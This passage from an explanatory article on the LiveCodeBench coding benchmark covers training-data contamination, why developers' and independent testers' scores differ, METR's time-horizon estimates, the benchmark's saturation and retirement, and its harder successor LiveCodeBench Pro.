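LiveCodeBench has no known public problems from after April 2025, so many of the models people want to compare have no clean window. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* lists cutoffs of August 2025 for GPT-5.4, December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. There are also essentially no problems newer than Kimi K2.6's April 2025 cutoff, and at most a month of problems newer than DeepSeek-V3.1's March 2025 cutoff.

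For these later models, a start date of January 2025 selects newer problems but not unseen ones. Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff is also impossible, because the benchmark has no problems from after it. A high score might come entirely from skill, but the problem dates can no longer help to show that.

In his talk, Jain gives two reasons for refreshing the problem set regularly. New problems are less likely to be in the training data, and they can be made harder as models improve, since a problem that was challenging six months earlier may no longer distinguish between models. These aims conflict, because raising the difficulty makes a drop in scores harder to interpret. Jain had worried that people would stay on one version, but AI labs did move to newer ones.

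Jain and colleagues also proposed a private test set that the team would use only to score submitted models. Jain's May 2026 dissertation still describes it as a plan. Meanwhile, anyone can apply the same method to contests held after April 2025, but they would have to collect the problems and, for LeetCode and recent AtCoder contests, make their own hidden tests.

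## How to read the scores that labs and trackers publish

Published LiveCodeBench scores come from a model's developer or from a tracker, a website that lists scores for many models. Some trackers run the tests themselves, and others only collect scores from elsewhere.

### What developers report

By 2025 Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek were using LiveCodeBench to present new models. The table below lists the six highest scores on There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools that collects developers' figures. The last column gives Vals AI's result from testing the same model on release_v6.

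| Model | Developer | Reported | Release and window | Developer's score | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | Not listed | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | April 2026 | Not listed | 89.6% | 86.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | Probably v6, August 2024 to May 2025 | 85.0% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | Not listed | 83.3% | 80.7% |
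| GLM 4.6 | Z.ai | September 2025 | Not listed | 82.8% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4 | Google | April 2026 | Not listed | 80.0% | – |

The directory gives no release or window for any of these scores. The window for Kimi K2.5 is a guess, made because the same 85% appears in Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on LiveCodeBench 2408*, a table for problems from those months.

In all five cases with two scores, the developer's is 1.1 to 6.0 points higher. Chance could explain most of the gaps individually, but it is less likely to explain why all five go the same way. Easier problems are also an unlikely cause if the developers used recent windows, since newer problems are harder. More likely, developers choose settings that suit their own models. DeepSeek's 93.5%, for example, comes from a mode that lets the model reason for an unusually long time. That is a fair measure of what the model can do, but customers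 who use a faster mode should expect weaker results.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the six, most likely because they don't report LiveCodeBench scores for their recent models. Vals AI has measured more than twenty of the two companies' models above 80%, so any scores the companies had published for those models would probably be on the list.

Trackers may agree only because they copied the same number. LLM Stats also ranks DeepSeek V4 Pro first with 93.5%, which is DeepSeek's own figure. LLM Reference lists the evaluator of several scores as "Not recorded" and describes one score, for GPT-5.5, as "approximate". It appears to list Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash at 91.9%. According to its note, the model could handle about 256,000 tokens (words or word fragments) at once in the test, while the version Alibaba sells can handle a million.

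### Why Gemini 3 Pro has four scores

Google's Gemini 3 Pro has at least four published scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reports 91.7% on its *LiveCodeBench Benchmark Leaderboard*. Wizwand lists 90.7% in its table for August 2024 to May 2025 and 86.9% in *Code Evaluation on LCB v6*. Vals AI reports 86.4%.

The table compares the two independent testers. Artificial Analysis' settings come from NVIDIA's documentation, which reproduces them so that others can repeat the test.

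| | Artificial Analysis | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| Problems | release_v5, July to December 2024, roughly 300 | release_v6, 1,055 |
| Attempts per problem | 3 | Not given |
| Temperature | 0 | Not given |
| Longest answer allowed | 16,384 tokens | Not given |
| Reasoning effort | High for Gemini 3 Pro | Not given |
| Prompt | Not in NVIDIA's settings | Not given |

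NVIDIA's copy may not exactly match the settings used for Gemini 3 Pro. The model used about 11,000 tokens per problem in Vals AI's test, so a 16,384-token limit would probably have cut off some of its longer answers. Artificial Analysis may well have set a higher limit.

The most obvious difference is the choice of problems, since only Vals AI's set includes the 175 newest, nearly half of them hard. But this probably explains no more than half of the 5.3-point gap. Wizwand's 90.7% is for a window of 454 problems, including those 175. Even if Gemini 3 Pro had solved all of the other 279, it would have needed about 133 of the newest 175, or 76%, to reach that score. If it solved 76% of the newest problems and 91.7% of the other 880 in release_v6, it would score 89.1% on the full release, 2.6 points below Artificial Analysis' figure and 2.7 above Vals AI's. This calculation combines results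 from different testers, so it gives only a rough limit.

Chance may account for some of the rest. The standard error is about 1.6 points for Artificial Analysis' score and 1.1 for Vals AI's. But the gap is almost the same for Gemini 3 Flash, at 5.2 points, which suggests a consistent difference between the two set-ups.

Reasoning effort could account for much of that difference. Vals AI lists Grok 3 Mini Reasoning twice at the same price. One entry scored 76.2% using about 16,300 tokens per problem, and the other scored 66.3% using about 4,500. The entries presumably differ in how much reasoning the tester requested. If so, that setting changed the score by about 10 points, twice the gap for Gemini 3 Pro. Different prompts, answer limits or grading software could also contribute, but there is no way to tell how much without Vals AI's settings.

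Both testers scored Gemini 3 Pro slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash, by 0.9 and 0.8 points. Comparing scores within one tester's table is therefore much safer than comparing them across testers.

### What to check before comparing two scores

Two scores are properly comparable only if the following details are available for both and are the same, or close enough not to matter:

- The release, the first and last contest dates, and the number of problems. "v6" alone could mean 1,055 problems or 175.
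- The scenario and the metric, normally code generation and pass@1, and the number of attempts per problem.
- The prompt, the temperature, the reasoning effort and the longest answer allowed.
- Whether the model could run code or search the web.
- The version of the tests, the time limit, and any corrections for known grading faults.

It also helps to know who ran the test, the exact version of each model, its training cutoff, and whether its developer trained it on older LiveCodeBench problems.

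Nous Research reports more of these details than most developers do. For NousCoder-14B, it gives the LiveCodeBench release, the exact dates, the number of problems and the prompt, so another developer could run its own model on exactly the same set. It also discloses that it trained the model on earlier problems.

### From 43% to 91%

Vals AI's table is the best single record of how scores have risen. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 43.4%. OpenAI's later reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 50.3% and 83.9%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5% in September 2026.

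The o1 score looks too low. It is below the 58.2% of GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model without reasoning, and far below the 71.5% of o3 Mini. Other results in the table are also odd. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did 10 points worse with reasoning on than off, and GLM 5.2 scored 69.5% although the versions before and after it both scored above 80%. Such results could occur if answers were cut off at the length limit or the software failed to extract the programs from them. The overall rise is too large for these errors to explain, but they may account for part of the jump from o1 to o3.

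Progress after o3 looks slow because scores had little room left to rise. Fable 5.1 scores only 6.6 percentage points higher than o3, but its failure rate is about two fifths lower, at 9.5% compared with 16.1%.

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has used LiveCodeBench to express progress in units of human working time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The method assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

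chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β · log₂(t / h)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as t grows. On METR's own software tasks β averages about 0.6, so a model has a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its horizon.

For LiveCodeBench, METR used problems from November 2024 to May 2025 and fitted the formula to models' scores on easy, medium and hard problems. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on a group of software and reasoning benchmarks that included LiveCodeBench, and those horizons doubled every two to six months. METR's own tasks had shown a similar trend, so the result made it less likely that the trend was specific to those tasks.

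The human times behind this are rough. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated typical times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems from his own practice for job interviews. The method spread the problems in each group from half to twice the typical time, so no problem was longer than 80 minutes and any longer horizon is an extrapolation. The fitted β was also much higher than 0.6. For the true value to be 0.6, hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones, but Kwa's estimates make them only five times as long. METR suspects that hard LiveCodeBench problems are harder in ways other than length, which is a good reason not to read a LiveCodeBench horizon as the amount of ordinary programming a model can take over.

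METR (2026) has since stressed how uncertain time horizons are, even on its own tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It also warned that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between domains.

### Saturation and retirement

The top three models on Vals AI's table are Claude Fable 5.1 with 90.5%, Claude Fable 5 with 89.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 89.5%. The first and third are about one point apart, and each score has a standard error of 0.9 points. The top 36 models all fall between 85% and 91%.

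Within that range, a higher rank is weak evidence that a model is better. GPT-5 Mini is in 21st place with 86.6%, ahead of the larger GPT-5 with 85.9% and the newer GPT-5.5 with 85.3%. Vals AI reports that models are nearly perfect on easy problems, so most of the differences come from the harder ones, where grading faults also distort scores the most.

Cost and speed now vary far more than accuracy. At the prices Vals AI lists, Fable 5.1 costs about 29 cents per problem and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 4 cents, assuming nearly all the tokens counted are output. Gemini 3.7 Flash took 15 seconds per problem and DeepSeek V4 took 12 minutes, though their scores were about one point apart. Someone choosing among these models to write short, self-contained programs would learn more from cost and speed than from the ranking.

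Vals AI has archived LiveCodeBench. Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its Intelligence Index, a combined score for comparing models, in version 4.0, released around the start of 2026. That version also removed MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. According to VentureBeat, the old tests no longer separated the leading models. Their replacements were GDPval-AA, which covers office tasks from 44 occupations, AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall and how often a model makes things up, and CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. The Decoder reported that the changes lowered the highest index score from 73 to 50.

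None of the three replacements is a coding test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes version 5.0 of the index, lists LiveCodeBench among its "legacy evaluations". Coding makes up a quarter of the index's total weight and is measured by two tests. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks that require changes to open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model completes on the command line. The FrontierCode tasks are private, which should reduce contamination.

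Artificial Analysis still calls LiveCodeBench "contamination-free" and its problems fresh on its leaderboard page. Those descriptions don't fit the problem window in NVIDIA's documentation, which ended almost a year before Gemini 3 Pro came out. Gemini 3 Pro's first place on the leaderboard probably reflects when Artificial Analysis stopped running the test, since the leaders it names don't include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1.

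### Contest problems and software work

A more basic objection is that contest problems are a poor sample of what programmers do. A contest problem is short and precisely worded, and the solution is a single new program. Programmers more often change a large existing project, where the request may be vague and a change in one file can break another.

LiveCodeBench's creators have answered that its rankings agree with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. This is some evidence that the benchmark measures more than the ability to solve puzzles. But most Chatbot Arena voters are also judging short answers, so the agreement is little evidence of how well models work on large projects.

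Jain accepts the objection in his dissertation, writing that contest programming "does not substitute for real-world software engineering". He recommends LiveCodeBench as a starting point, alongside tests closer to the intended use. Two of his later benchmarks are of that kind. R2E takes functions from real projects on GitHub and has a model recreate each one from its description. It then checks that the new function behaves like the original on the same inputs. The benchmark has 246 tasks from 137 projects. Models did worse on it than on HumanEval, often because they misunderstood how to use other functions in the project. LiveCodeBench can't reveal this mistake because its problems are self-contained.

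The other benchmark, GSO, tests whether models can make existing software run faster without changing what it does. The models Jain and his co-workers tested achieved a speedup comparable to an expert's on fewer than 5% of tasks. Newer models may do much better, but the result shows how greatly performance on the two skills could differ at the time.

Some recent models also rank differently on LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix reported faults in real projects. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 overtook Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified with a score of 80.9%, according to VentureBeat. On Vals AI's LiveCodeBench table, Opus 4.5 is 2.7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro and also trails the much cheaper GPT-5 Mini. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is small, but a team that chose between them for maintenance work by LiveCodeBench rank would have picked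 the one with the lower SWE-bench Verified score.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

*LiveCodeBench Pro* uses harder contest problems than the original benchmark. A team led from New York University and Princeton built it. The team included medalists from international programming contests but none of the original benchmark's ten authors. The first version, from June 2025, had 584 problems from Codeforces, the university contest ICPC and the school contest IOI. The team left out LeetCode problems because it considered them easier and especially prone to contamination. The team collects problems while contests are running, before solutions appear online.

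Difficulty follows the rating system on Codeforces, where a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and the rest as hard. The original LiveCodeBench only included Codeforces problems rated up to 1300, so all of them would count as easy on this scale.

The team also rates each model on the same scale as human contestants. In the first results, OpenAI's o4-mini-high led with a rating of 2116, in the top 1.5% of contestants. It solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in second place, solved 25.4% of the medium problems. On Vals AI's LiveCodeBench table, o4-mini and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro are only three points apart, so the gap is much wider on the harder problems than on the older benchmark. The percentages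 are all consistent with 71 problems per level, in which case the two models would have solved 38 and 18 medium problems.

The team also sorted the problems by the kind of thinking they require. Models did well on problems that needed only a known technique or a long chain of logic, and badly on those that required spotting an unexpected pattern or handling many special cases.

Those results are now out of date. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaderboard, with entries checked in May 2026, lists GPT-5 at 2176, Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. By the usual rating formula, a contestant rated 2887 has about a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, compared with less than 1% for one rated 2116. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by 448 rating points on this leaderboard, but by only 2.1 percentage points on Vals AI's LiveCodeBench table.

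LiveCodeBench Pro appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and the UK government's Inspect Evals collection includes a version that other testers can run. It is now better than LiveCodeBench for comparing the strongest models on contest problems, provided the ratings come from the same set of problems. Its problems are still self-contained puzzles, so it is no better as a test of ordinary software work.
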